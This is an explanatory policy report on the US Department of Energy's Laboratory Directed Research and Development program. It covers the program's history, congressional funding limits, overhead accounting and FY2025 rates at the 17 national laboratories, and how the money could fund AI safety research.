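# Laboratory Directed Research and Development funds as seed money for AI safety work

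## What is Laboratory Directed Research and Development, and where does the money come from?

Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) is research that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories choose for themselves and fund by adding a charge to their other work. The laboratories spent $1.01 billion on 2,648 LDRD projects in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Some of these projects are about AI safety. They study how AI systems fail, how attackers can exploit them, and how to find weaknesses before anyone relies on the systems. A laboratory director can start such work without waiting for Congress or a federal program office to request it. LDRD could therefore provide seed money, which supports an idea until it is developed enough that someone else might fund it.

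### The laboratories and their contractors

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. The department's *Office of Laboratory Policy* describes their work as research that suits neither universities nor private companies, because of its scope, the equipment it needs or the mix of disciplines involved. Brian Anderson, then director of the National Energy Technology Laboratory, pointed out in *The NETL Unique Advantage of Being a Government-Owned, Government-Operated Laboratory* that his was the only one the government runs itself. Contractors run the other 16.

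At a typical Department of Energy laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment. A contractor employs the scientists, runs the laboratory under a management and operating contract, and recovers its costs from the department. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, and the department has kept to it with few exceptions (Department of Energy, 2021). Some contractors are universities or research institutes, such as Princeton University, which runs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Others are companies that exist to run a single laboratory. The council of laboratory directors, NLDC (2021), listed three: Triad National Security at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security at Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia at Sandia.

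Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the weapons laboratories, do the research behind the country's nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency within the Department of Energy, oversees them. In fiscal year 2025 they accounted for about half of the costs on which the 17 laboratories calculate the LDRD charge, and for two-thirds of LDRD spending. They also do much work for other parts of government. Sandia did $1.29 billion of work for the Department of Defense that year, more than a quarter of its total.

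### From discretionary research to LDRD

The practice is much older than the name. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories in the early decades of the Cold War, let them keep some funding for their own staff's ideas. According to the Department of Energy, the commission wanted the laboratories to stay intellectually active and respond quickly to new science, and expected this freedom to help them keep their best people.

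In June 1977, Congress passed a law allowing a contractor-run laboratory, with approval from Washington, to spend "a reasonable amount of its operating budget" on projects that its employees suggested, up to the pilot stage of development. The wording is still in force in the US Code's *Employee-suggested research projects; approval; funding; reports* (2021), which also requires each director to set up an internal review to decide which projects to fund. Congress did not define "reasonable", although an earlier House draft would have capped the amount at half of one percent. The laboratories later ran these efforts under various names. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History* lists exploratory studies, discretionary R&D, program development research and "seed money".

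The department then tried to formalize the practice with an Exploratory Research and Development Program, which it dates to 1985. Only a few years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, traced the program to an order of 13 December 1983. The two dates may not conflict, since the yearly funding levels GAO reported for the program start with fiscal year 1985.

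GAO's *Energy Management* (1990) describes how three laboratories applied the same authority differently, even under a formal program. Sandia charged 5 percent, but only to customers outside the Energy Department. Livermore charged all of its customers and raised about 2 percent of its operating budget. Los Alamos also charged everyone, and took an average of about 7.6 percent between fiscal years 1984 and 1988, although the department capped exploratory research at 2 percent. Los Alamos justified the excess by classing most of the money as "basic research", which it and the department considered outside the exploratory program. The auditors saw no basis for that distinction. They also found that Los Alamos had used more than $2.6 million of the basic research money to cover costs it had failed to collect from outside customers.

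By then the department was already drafting guidance to put all discretionary research under one set of rules. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991, Congress added a new authority for laboratories with national security funding, and in 1991 the department gave the program its present name. GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) dates the start to fiscal year 1992, which began in October 1991, and describes LDRD as a merger of the exploratory program with the other discretionary work. After that merger, Los Alamos could no longer use the argument it had relied on.

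The current rules are in the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), known as Order 413.2D, which the department approved on 5 August 2026 to replace a version from 2018. It sets three objectives:

- to keep the laboratories scientifically and technically strong through research at the leading edge of their fields;
- to make the laboratories more agile, so that they can respond to national security, energy and environmental challenges;
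- to attract, retain and develop the future scientific and technical workforce.

These three headings are not specific to any field of research, so a proposal to test a language model for weaknesses competes under the same headings as one about fusion or new alloys.

The workforce objective matters at the weapons laboratories because their main work does not readily attract new scientists and often requires a security clearance, which takes time to get. GAO's *Federal Research* (2004) reported that 262 of the 427 postdoctoral researchers at Los Alamos charged substantial time to LDRD. A later GAO audit, as summarized by the trade publication Exchange Monitor, found that LDRD paid for some of the working time of 4,556 people at the three weapons laboratories in fiscal year 2015, or 16.2 percent of all positions. Only 1,015 of them spent at least half their time on LDRD work. A project can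 therefore serve the program's purposes by bringing a researcher into the laboratory, even if its technical idea fails.

The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD)* describes the program as a proving ground for concepts that the department's own programs often take up later. Projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months.

### How the charge works

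The calculation begins with a laboratory's cost base, which is its operating and capital equipment costs for the year. The base includes work for outside sponsors and, according to the financial rules in the Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022), minor construction. It excludes line-item construction, meaning the large building projects that Congress funds individually. It also excludes LDRD itself, since the program would otherwise be charged on its own costs. Laboratories also leave out costs that the contractor may not bill to the government, because including them would make the contractor pay for part of the program itself.

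The laboratory then sets an LDRD budget within the limit that Congress allows. It divides that budget by the cost base to get the LDRD rate, which it applies to the costs of every program, whoever the customer is. The money goes into a common pool, from which the director funds the chosen projects. When one contractor-run laboratory does work for another, only the laboratory performing the work applies its rate, so that no customer pays twice on the same costs.

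Livermore's rate in fiscal year 2025 was 5.92 percent. For every $1 million of cost base, then, the laboratory collected about $59,200 for LDRD:

$1,000,000 × 0.0592 = $59,200

The charge is added to the base, so the customer pays about $1,059,200 before any other charges outside the base. LDRD makes up about 5.6 percent of that bill, slightly less than the official rate. Livermore had 247 LDRD projects that year at an average cost of about $716,000, so it took about $12 million of other work to support one average project for a year.

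A dollar of LDRD money also pays for more work than a dollar from an ordinary sponsor, because Congress forbids the laboratories to charge LDRD projects for general and administrative costs, such as the expense of running the laboratory as a whole. The projects still pay other indirect costs.

The legal reason for charging everyone the same rate is that Congress does not allow a laboratory to charge any individual program, project or activity more than the maximum percentage for LDRD. A uniform rate guarantees this, provided that the total stays within the limit. Exempting some sponsors could push the rate for the others above it. In fiscal year 2025, Sandia raised $265 million from a cost base of $4.84 billion, a rate of 5.48 percent. Outside sponsors accounted for $1.40 billion of that base. If Sandia had exempted them and raised the same sum from the Energy Department's programs alone,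 the rate on those programs would have been 7.7 percent, above the 7 percent that the law allowed.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory's program is funded differently because the laboratory has no contractor whose overhead could include the charge. Congress made the laboratory eligible for the program starting in fiscal year 2021 and let the Secretary of Energy deposit part of the laboratory's funds in a special account instead. The sums are small, at about $3 million in fiscal year 2025.

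### Why outside sponsors pay

Work for sponsors other than the Energy Department is called Strategic Partnership Projects. Most of these sponsors are other federal agencies, and some are private organizations. The Department of Defense is by far the largest. This work made up $4.0 billion of the $23.7 billion cost base in fiscal year 2025. These sponsors supplied an estimated $174 million or so of that year's LDRD money, about 17 percent, based on multiplying each laboratory's outside work by its LDRD rate.

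When the Department of Homeland Security hires a national laboratory, a few percent of the bill pays for research that the laboratory director chose, even though Congress gave the department the money for a particular purpose. The House appropriations subcommittee for energy asked GAO about this arrangement. GAO reasoned that a 1998 law requires the Energy Department to recover its full costs when it does research for another agency, and that those costs include what it owes its contractor under a contract that includes an amount for LDRD. In GAO's reading, the outside agency has no legal relationship with the contractor. It pays a price to the Energy Department, much as it would pay a private supplier whose prices cover the supplier's own research.

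The argument is sound as accounting, but it did not answer all of Congress's objections. In its report on the fiscal year 2004 spending bill, which the Department of Energy reprints, the House Appropriations Committee called the charge a "tax". It complained that directors could freely pool defense and non-defense money, although Congress budgets the two separately. The department's remedy for outside sponsors was a clause in the funding agreement acknowledging that LDRD benefits the sponsor and is consistent with the sponsor's own appropriations. The committee thought this was too easy a fix, since its investigators had found that only slightly more than half of the outside customers could reliably certify this and that most signed because they saw no alternative.

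GAO's auditors found less cause for concern the following year. Senior officials at six agencies told them that the charge did not stop their agencies from complying with the law, and nobody could name a case in which a customer had refused to pay. These findings are compatible with the committee's, because an agency can have no objection to a small overhead charge and still be unable to say what the money bought. Some of the agencies' research managers knew the program in detail, while those at the Department of Transportation, which paid for little work at the laboratories, were less familiar with it.

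The basic arrangement has stayed in place since then. Each proposal to a federal sponsor must state how much of the money will go to LDRD, and the sponsor must still acknowledge this. A 2002 law also requires LDRD funded by the Department of Homeland Security to support that department's missions.

### Why LDRD has no budget line

Congress appropriates money to programs such as weapons research or nuclear energy. These programs pay the laboratories for work, and the price includes a charge for LDRD. LDRD therefore has no appropriation of its own, much as a laboratory's accounting department has none.

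Congress could have funded LDRD directly rather than through overhead. When GAO made its comparison in 2004, Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the Air Force, had a similar program of research at its director's discretion. Congress funded that program with about $25 million a year in the defense budget, and the laboratory added nothing to its customers' bills. The House committee sought a similar arrangement for the Energy Department in its report on the fiscal year 2001 bill, which directed the department to request LDRD money as a separate item in each appropriation account. The committee objected that the existing method took LDRD "off the top" of every program and so protected it from the competition that other research faced. The conferees who settled the final bill allowed a charge of 6 percent, which stayed in overhead, and asked for a yearly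 financial report.

A laboratory can therefore begin work on AI security without persuading Congress to create a program for it. The size of the LDRD pool depends on how much other business the laboratory has, not on how popular the subject is in Washington. It is also impossible to say whether a given AI project used weapons money or Homeland Security money. Officials told GAO that cost accounting standards require the laboratories to pool LDRD funds and that the department does not trace them back to their sources.

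The laboratories check whether each group of customers gets enough relevant research for its money. They sort projects by relevance to defense, non-defense and homeland security missions, and compare the value of the relevant projects with what each group paid in. A project may count in more than one category, which makes the test fairly easy to pass. In fiscal year 2003, the laboratories spent about $356 million on LDRD. The department judged that $268 million supported projects that benefited defense missions and $283 million supported projects that benefited non-defense missions. These figures add up to $551 million because some projects were counted in both categories. Double counting is defensible for basic research, since a better sensor may help both a weapons inspector and a customs officer, but it means that the mission categories cannot be used as a breakdown of spending.

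### How much the charge raises

LDRD spending has nearly doubled since fiscal year 2014. The figures up to fiscal year 2023 come from the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*, and the fiscal year 2024 figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The last column is the total divided by the number of projects. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

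| Fiscal year | LDRD spending ($ million) | Projects | Average per project ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 527 | 1,662 | 317,000 |
| 2015 | 542 | 1,741 | 311,000 |
| 2016 | 566 | 1,788 | 316,000 |
| 2017 | 575 | 1,851 | 311,000 |
| 2018 | 591 | 1,986 | 297,000 |
| 2019 | 637 | 2,034 | 313,000 |
| 2020 | 686 | 2,207 | 311,000 |
| 2021 | 734 | 2,394 | 307,000 |
| 2022 | 783 | 2,403 | 326,000 |
| 2023 | 872 | 2,485 | 351,000 |
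| 2024 | 986 | 2,649 | 372,000 |
| 2025 | 1,007 | 2,648 | 380,000 |

Until about 2021, the extra money mostly paid for more projects, and average annual spending per project hardly changed. Since then, the average has risen as well. A three-year project at this level would cost more than $1 million in total.

LDRD seems to have grown mainly because the laboratories have more work to charge, not because they take a larger share. It amounted to 4.25 percent of the cost base in fiscal year 2025. In fiscal year 2003, when only nine laboratories took part, GAO put it at 4.5 percent of their operating funds. The comparison is rough because the laboratories that have joined since then tend to have small programs. The latest year fits this pattern, with spending up 2 percent, the cost base up a little over 1 percent, and one fewer project.

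Nuclear weapons plants and the Nevada National Security Site have smaller programs of the same type. In fiscal year 2025, the plants' programs spent $114 million and the Nevada site's spent $16 million.

### Three kinds of AI project

The department's annual report divides this spending by laboratory, not by subject. Anyone who wants to know how much goes to AI safety has to sort the projects individually, and the total depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. Three categories, illustrated with invented examples, cover the cases that are easiest to confuse.

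A core AI safety project mainly aims to find, measure or reduce ways in which AI systems fail, can be attacked or can cause harm. For example, a laboratory might use an image classifier to look for cracks in X-rays of metal parts. A team might investigate whether an attacker could make the classifier miss one kind of crack by tampering with a few hundred training images, and then build a test that detects the tampering. This is a core project because the team is studying the AI system itself, and the project would have no result if the team learned nothing about how such systems fail.

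An adjacent project builds AI for another purpose and works on its reliability along the way. A materials group might train a neural network to predict when an alloy will break, and add error estimates so that engineers know when to distrust a prediction. Those estimates could be useful far outside materials science. But the group's goal is to understand the alloy, so it would presumably drop the network, along with the error estimates, if a conventional simulation worked better.

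AI for security means using AI to defend networks or detect threats. For example, a team might protect a power grid with a model that watches traffic on the grid's control network and flags signs of an intruder. Titles are especially misleading in this category because "AI security" can mean either using AI to defend a network or defending an AI system against attack. If the same team set out mainly to learn how an intruder could fool its model, the project would belong in the core category.

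If a laboratory has 200 LDRD projects, of which 4 are core, 12 are adjacent and 10 use AI for security, a strict count puts AI safety at 2 percent of the portfolio. Including the adjacent projects raises the share to 8 percent, and including AI for security raises it to 13 percent, though the laboratory's work is the same. Money is harder to count because a project may spend only part of its budget on safety. If an alloy project spends a tenth of its budget on error estimates, crediting the whole budget to AI safety overstates the effort tenfold, while leaving the project out misses work that may be useful. Public project summaries rarely show how a budget is divided. The most defensible approach is probably to report the core count and show the other two categories beside it, without adding the three together.

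## How has Congress limited the program, and do the limits bind?

Since fiscal year 1991, Congress has limited each laboratory's LDRD budget to a percentage of the laboratory's funding. A laboratory that already spends up to its limit can start a core AI safety project only in place of another project. If the laboratory is well below its limit, as 13 of the 17 were in fiscal year 2025, the director could add the project and slightly raise the charge on other work.

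### How the percentage changed

| Fiscal year | Limit on LDRD | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6% | Applied to laboratories with national security funding |
| 2000 | 4% | |
| 2001 | 6% | Congress asked for a yearly financial report |
| 2006 | 8% | LDRD projects had to carry overhead; all laboratories became eligible |
| 2014 | 6% | |
| 2016 | 5% to 7% at the weapons laboratories, 6% elsewhere | The weapons laboratories gained a guaranteed minimum |

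The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991 set the original 6 percent to keep laboratories with national security funding strong in "defense-related scientific disciplines". Congress later changed the percentage but kept that wording in the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*.

Later in the 1990s, Congress also restricted how some of the money could be used. LDRD paid for with weapons funding must support the Energy Department's national security mission, and LDRD paid for with defense cleanup funding must support the cleanup mission. These restrictions matter for AI safety because NNSA pays for about three-quarters of the work in the weapons laboratories' cost base. A project on attacks against the AI models that weapons engineers use would easily fit the national security mission, but a study of how chatbots affect teenagers would be harder to justify.

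The 4 percent limit appeared in the spending bill for fiscal year 2000, and the House Appropriations Committee tried to keep it the next year. According to the committee's report, which the Department of Energy reprints, the department expected the laboratories to spend $300 million on LDRD in fiscal year 2001. The committee wanted to hold them to about $200 million. It thought LDRD funding lacked "visibility and accountability". The final bill restored the 6 percent limit.

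The increase to 8 percent in fiscal year 2006 was meant to offset an accounting change, according to the conference report in the Department of Energy's legislative history, so it was less generous than it looks. Congress was worried about how much overhead its programs were paying, and the conferees wanted LDRD projects to carry overhead charges like directly funded work. Without a higher limit, that would have left less money for research. Under the report, LDRD was not to fall below 6 percent of the department's national security funding at the laboratories. The law that raised the limit also made all of the department's laboratories eligible.

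In January 2014, Congress lowered the limit to 6 percent again, without giving a reason or mentioning overhead. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016 gave the weapons laboratories their own range. Under the general rule, the Secretary of Energy "may authorize" up to 6 percent at a laboratory such as Oak Ridge, but the secretary "shall provide" at least 5 percent at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. A future secretary could therefore shrink the program at Oak Ridge without a change in the law, while only Congress could lower the rate below 5 percent at the weapons laboratories.

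### Where the limits are now

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, moved these provisions from Title 50 of the U.S. Code to Title 10, which covers the armed forces, without changing the percentages. Section 6331, *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), now sets the range for the weapons laboratories, and section 6333, *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025), sets the general 6 percent limit. The U.S. Code lists the older provision as repealed and restated in Title 10.

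The Department of Energy's August 2026 order cites the new section numbers but gives three of them the wrong headings, including one about retirement pay. The order requires each laboratory to stay within whatever limit Congress has set and doesn't state a percentage, so a new limit would take effect without a new order.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes only technical corrections and would leave the percentages unchanged. One correction replaces the phrase "in this Act", which made sense only when the provision was part of a spending law.

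Cuts to the laboratories' overall funding might constrain LDRD. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* reported that the House Armed Services Committee would authorize $32.80 billion for NNSA, about what the administration requested, while the House Appropriations Committee would provide only $27.07 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee had not yet reported a bill. If the lower figure prevailed and some of the reduction fell on the weapons laboratories, they would collect less for LDRD than under the request, even at an unchanged rate.

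### What a percentage buys

A given percentage supports much less research if LDRD projects have to pay a share of a laboratory's general and administrative overhead.

The figures from 2006 give an idea of the size of the effect. The conferees raised the limit from 6 to 8 percent so that LDRD could pay overhead without losing research, which allows for overhead of up to a quarter of the LDRD budget. Suppose that a laboratory has a cost base of $1 billion and charges the maximum:

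- At 8 percent with overhead, it raises $80 million. Overhead takes $20 million and research gets $60 million.
- At 6 percent with the same share of overhead, it raises $60 million. Overhead takes $15 million and research gets $45 million.
- At 6 percent without overhead, it raises $60 million and research gets all of it.

If overhead took a quarter of the allowance, the 2014 cut to 6 percent left the laboratory with research worth only 4.5 percent of its cost base. Removing overhead later would have increased that research by a third without changing the official limit. The increase varied between laboratories because their overhead did, but a 6 percent limit allows more research today than it did in 2014.

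Congress ended general overhead charges on LDRD in stages. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017 set up a trial of the change at the weapons laboratories, and the agreement on that year's spending bill directed the Department of Energy to stop its contractors from charging general overhead to LDRD. A 2018 law imposed the ban at the department's other laboratories, according to its financial handbook, and the defense act for fiscal year 2023 made the ban permanent at the weapons laboratories.

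The original law required NNSA to report on the trial's costs, benefits and risks, and a later amendment required the report to cover the effects on other programs specifically. Congress then postponed the deadline from February 2020 to February 2025. In December 2022, more than two years before the new deadline, it repealed the trial and made the ban permanent.

The ban makes an LDRD dollar go further partly by moving overhead costs to the programs that already pay for LDRD, because the cost of running the laboratory does not go away when LDRD stops contributing. Livermore's LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025 was about 5.6 percent of its cost base and LDRD combined. If the laboratory would otherwise have spread general overhead evenly over all of that spending, its customers now pay the 5.6 percent of overhead that LDRD would have paid. That cost appears in the general overhead rate, not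 the LDRD rate.

### The argument that LDRD is a tax

In its reports on the 2001 and 2004 spending bills, the House committee objected both to the size of the limit and to funding LDRD through a charge on every program, because Congress could neither see that charge in the budget nor direct it. The committee did not oppose the research, and its 2004 report described LDRD as crucial to attracting and keeping scientists.

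Department officials answered that LDRD was a normal cost of doing business, and GAO had found the laboratories' selection and review procedures adequate to ensure compliance with the department's guidelines. These points only partly answer the objection. The committee wanted Congress to judge whether an LDRD project was worth more than the weapons or energy research that would otherwise have had the money, and even a good review can only establish that one LDRD proposal is better than another.

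The arrangement was also unusual. When the House subcommittee asked which other agencies did something similar, GAO found only one other federal laboratory that charged outside agencies to support such a program, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It charged other agencies 0.025 percent on large projects, which raised about $91,000 in fiscal year 2003, compared with $3.5 million that NASA itself put into the fund. The Army and Navy paid for their in-house programs entirely from their own appropriations.

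GAO examined the limits again in 2016, when Congress asked how they compared with those at the Defense Department. It found that in fiscal year 2015, before the weapons laboratories had their own range, all of the Energy Department's laboratories had the same 6 percent limit. One comparable Defense Department program could use up to 3 percent of laboratory funding. Another was limited to 2.5 percent of the military services' basic research budgets, a much narrower base. The Energy Department's laboratories were therefore allowed at least twice as much. GAO made no recommendations, and the comparison does not show which limit is right, since weapons laboratories may need more discretionary research than a typical military laboratory does.

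#### Defense money and civilian money

The committee saw separate LDRD accounts as the only obvious remedy for the pooling of defense and civilian money, but it was not ready to require them.

The department replied that LDRD projects are new concepts that often benefit both defense and civilian work, so nobody can reliably sort them in advance. Officials at the weapons laboratories cited to GAO the example of sensors for traces of radiological and biological agents, which had helped both nuclear nonproliferation and homeland security. The subcommittee had asked whether the department's procedures amounted to a firewall between defense and civilian money. GAO's answer shows that they did not, because the department did not distinguish between the two when it approved projects.

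The accounts for fiscal year 2003 can still give some idea of whether one side was subsidizing the other. Defense customers contributed $243 million of the $356 million that the laboratories spent, and other customers contributed $113 million. The department's totals of $268 million for projects that benefited defense and $283 million for those that benefited other missions overlap. If every project belonged to at least one group, the overlap was $195 million:

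$268 million + $283 million − $356 million = $195 million

That leaves $73 million for defense alone and $88 million for other missions alone. Assigning $170 million of the overlap to defense and $25 million to the other missions would give each group of customers exactly what it paid for, without counting any dollar twice. The double counting is therefore less damaging than it first appears, provided that the $195 million of shared projects did benefit both sides. The laboratories made that judgment about their own work.

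In 2004, a department official also had to review each project and confirm that it supported the national security mission before the director approved it. The order of August 2026 removed this requirement. Federal site offices still authorize each laboratory's program as a whole but no longer have to agree to each project. The laboratories must still supply data showing that they have complied with the restrictions on defense, cleanup and homeland security money.

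#### Whether outside agencies agree to pay

The committee had objected that most outside agencies signed the department's acknowledgment about LDRD because they had no alternative. GAO found that the department had also been careless in telling agencies about the charge. In December 2003, the department sent an explanation to the chief financial officers of 22 agencies without naming a contact person in each office. The responsible officials at the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO they had never received it, and GAO had to show them the documents before they could comment.

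Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested that the Energy Department send each agency an annual notice about LDRD work at the laboratories where that agency spent money, so that the agency could judge for itself whether the research was useful. This seems a more serious answer to the committee than a standard clause in every contract. An agency that pays for cybersecurity work at Sandia, for example, could see whether Sandia's LDRD projects on AI were relevant to it.

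The Secretary of Energy must also affirm each year that LDRD benefits the agencies that pay for it and is consistent with their appropriations. The affirmation Secretary Chris Wright signed for fiscal year 2025 covers only the benefit to the agencies, and the statement about their appropriations is in the report's summary. The affirmation adds little independent evidence because Wright based it partly on the agencies' own acknowledgments, which the committee had dismissed as too easy a solution.

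The National Institutes of Health obtained different terms in a 1998 agreement, under which its grants to the laboratories include no extra allowance for LDRD. The laboratories may still recover the cost from the total grant, so the charge leaves less money for research instead of making the grant larger. In practice, any customer with a fixed budget is in much the same position.

### Room under the limits in fiscal year 2025

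The table below uses the Department of Energy's figures for cost base, spending and rates. The last column shows how much more each laboratory could have spent before reaching 7 percent at the weapons laboratories or 6 percent elsewhere. The fiscal year 2003 rates come from GAO and cover the nine laboratories that had programs then. They count only federal money, so the comparison between the two years is approximate.

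| Laboratory | Cost base ($ million) | LDRD ($ million) | Rate, 2025 | Rate, 2003 | Unused room ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 4,843 | 265.4 | 5.48% | 5.7% | 73.6 |
| Los Alamos | 4,101 | 227.3 | 5.54% | 5.4% | 59.8 |
| Livermore | 2,986 | 176.8 | 5.92% | 6.0% | 32.2 |
| Oak Ridge | 2,127 | 65.4 | 3.07% | 2.3% | 62.3 |
| Idaho | 1,967 | 57.7 | 2.93% | 2.8% | 60.3 |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,583 | 47.4 | 2.99% | 3.8% | 47.6 |
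| Lawrence Berkeley | 1,208 | 29.3 | 2.43% | 2.4% | 43.2 |
| Argonne | 1,206 | 34.2 | 2.84% | 4.4% | 38.1 |
| National Renewable Energy | 891 | 34.3 | 3.85% | – | 19.1 |
| Brookhaven | 729 | 26.0 | 3.57% | 1.8% | 17.7 |
| SLAC | 579 | 11.9 | 2.06% | – | 22.8 |
| Fermi | 408 | 3.0 | 0.74% | – | 21.4 |
| Savannah River | 356 | 10.5 | 2.96% | – | 10.8 |
| National Energy Technology | 275 | 3.1 | 1.13% | – | 13.4 |
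| Thomas Jefferson | 210 | 2.9 | 1.39% | – | 9.7 |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 151 | 8.9 | 5.90% | – | 0.2 |
| Ames | 68 | 2.7 | 3.92% | – | 1.4 |

The three weapons laboratories spent $669 million, or 66 percent of the total. The other 14 spent $337 million, about 2.9 percent of their combined cost base of $11.76 billion. That was about $368 million less than the $705 million they could have spent at 6 percent. Of these laboratories, Oak Ridge, Idaho, Pacific Northwest, Lawrence Berkeley and Argonne account for more than two-thirds of the difference.

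Princeton is the exception, because it could have added only about $150,000, less than its average project cost. A director there who wanted to start work on AI safety would have had to take the money from something else.

The 2003 rates support the view that the general limit has little effect at most laboratories. Between the two years, Congress raised the limit to 8 percent, then lowered it, and changed the treatment of overhead twice. Yet Lawrence Berkeley's rate was 2.4 percent in both years, and Idaho's rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. Argonne's and Brookhaven's rates changed much more, but in opposite directions, which is hard to attribute to a limit that applied to both.

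A lower limit would bind at some laboratories. Returning all laboratories to a 4 percent limit would have cut LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025 by about $195 million, almost all of it at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore. Princeton would have lost about $3 million and the other 13 laboratories nothing. Congress would also have to repeal the minimum for the weapons laboratories to make this change.

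#### Two different denominators

The unused room is an estimate because the percentages in the law and the published rates use different bases. The law sets the weapons laboratories' range as a share of the money the Energy Department provides for national security activities, and the general limit as a share of the money the department makes available for activities at the laboratories. The published rates use the cost base, which includes outside work but not LDRD itself.

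Including outside work in the cost base raises the allowed amount. Leaving out LDRD lowers it, since 6 percent of a total that includes LDRD would be about 6.4 percent of the cost base. At Princeton, LDRD was 5.90 percent of the cost base but 6.08 percent of the part that the Energy Department paid for. Princeton did not break the limit, because outside sponsors contributed some of the LDRD money. But a laboratory this close to the limit can appear to be above or below it, depending on the base used.

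The minimum at the weapons laboratories also depends on the choice of base. It is $596 million if the 5 percent applies to their whole cost base, but closer to $446 million if only their NNSA-funded work counts as national security activity. Even the lower figure is 44 percent of all LDRD spending in fiscal year 2025, so the minimum protects a large part of the program.

It is less clear why no weapons laboratory charges more than 6 percent when the law allows 7. One possible explanation is that the higher limit covers national security money, but these laboratories also work for the department's science and energy offices, including $127 million of work for the Office of Science at Los Alamos. If the general 6 percent limit still applies to that work, and a laboratory must charge every program the same rate, then its practical ceiling is 6 percent. The department's financial handbook does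 not make this distinction and gives 5 to 7 percent as the range for NNSA laboratories. The directors may also have felt less need to raise their rates once LDRD projects stopped paying general overhead. If 6 percent is the real ceiling, Livermore has only about $2.4 million to spare and is almost as constrained as Princeton.

### Why most laboratories stay below the limit

Part of the explanation is probably that most laboratories need LDRD less than the weapons laboratories do. Managers at the weapons laboratories told GAO in 2004 that their regular programs offered little opportunity for basic research. At the department's Office of Science laboratories, basic research is the regular program, and managers there considered LDRD important but less essential. Need cannot be the whole explanation, because Idaho's managers also said that LDRD played a major role in recruiting and keeping good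 staff, yet their laboratory charged 2.8 percent.

A higher rate also takes money from existing work. If all 14 laboratories had charged 6 percent in fiscal year 2025 and their customers had paid no more in total, about $347 million would have moved from the customers' own projects to LDRD. This is less than the $368 million calculated above because the cost base would have shrunk. The loss would be especially visible at a laboratory with one main sponsor and a large machine to operate. The Office of Science paid for at least 88 percent of the cost base at Fermi, Thomas Jefferson and SLAC, which all run particle accelerators, and none of the three charged much more than 2 percent.

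Princeton is again an exception, because it charged nearly the maximum even though the Office of Science paid for 95 percent of its cost base. This suggests that directors and the federal officials who authorize their programs have a real choice about the rate. Resistance from outside customers seems a weaker explanation for low rates. Sandia did 29 percent of its work for outside sponsors while charging 5.48 percent, and GAO found no case of an agency refusing to pay.

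A laboratory constrained by its limit might also look for ways around it, as Los Alamos did in the 1980s. In 2003, the department's inspector general said Idaho might have misused a separate "Strategic Initiative Fund" for LDRD projects. The department's acting chief financial officer reviewed the spending and concluded that Idaho had neither misused the money nor exceeded its LDRD limit, and the inspector general accepted this. GAO then asked about the practice at all nine laboratories in the program, and officials reported no case of a laboratory using other funds to supplement LDRD.

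AI safety research would use little of the room left under the limit. Ten new projects at the national average of $380,000 would cost $3.8 million a year. At Oak Ridge, that would raise the LDRD rate from 3.07 percent to about 3.25 percent, and a customer with $1 million of work there would pay roughly $1,800 more.

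## How does a laboratory choose which projects to fund?

Each laboratory runs a competition among its own staff. *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a science policy think tank, describes the usual steps. The laboratory invites proposals once a year, internal committees review their scientific merit and strategic relevance, and the director approves the winners. A researcher with an idea about AI safety therefore has to convince colleagues and managers at the laboratory before convincing anyone in Washington.

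### What the rules require

The Department of Energy's Order 413.2D requires only that a project's subject be in a "forefront" area of science and technology that is relevant to the missions of the department or NNSA. The order does not define "forefront" or "relevant", so in practice each laboratory decides what they mean.

A project must also count as basic research, applied research or experimental development under the White House budget office's definitions. Experimental development covers building prototypes and improving methods, but not running a finished product. A team could use LDRD to invent a way of catching false answers from a laboratory's chatbot, but not to pay the people who check its answers every day.

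The order describes the expected projects as "relatively small" but gives no dollar figure. The 2006 version required a senior federal official to approve any project longer than the normal 36 months. The current version keeps the word "normally" but has no procedure for exceptions, so the laboratory presumably decides on them.

To select projects, the laboratory must use internal peer review, review by technical managers, or both. It does not have to bring in outside reviewers. This hardly matters in a large field such as materials science, because a national laboratory has plenty of people who can judge a proposal without having a stake in it. But if a laboratory has only four or five specialists in attacks on AI models, and most of them sign the same proposal, the reviewers will come from neighboring fields and may find it difficult to tell a new idea from a familiar one.

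The order also says that a "significant number" of the selected projects should come independently from individual researchers or small multidisciplinary teams, but it does not specify how many. This rule is presumably meant to stop managers from using the whole fund for their own plans, and it somewhat protects researchers whose topics are not yet laboratory priorities.

The laboratory must describe its selection process and funding areas in a program plan. The department's site office, which oversees the contractor locally, must approve the plan at least every five years, and sooner if the selection process changes significantly. A director could probably add AI safety as a theme within an existing competition without a new plan, since the process would stay the same.

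### What LDRD may not pay for

The order forbids four uses of the money:

- replacing or increasing the funding of a specific task that the department or another customer already pays for, or of a task on which Congress or the department has set a spending limit;
- projects that need other money to reach their technical goals;
- construction, including design work beyond the preliminary phase;
- general-purpose capital spending, except for equipment that a project clearly needs and the laboratory does not have readily available.

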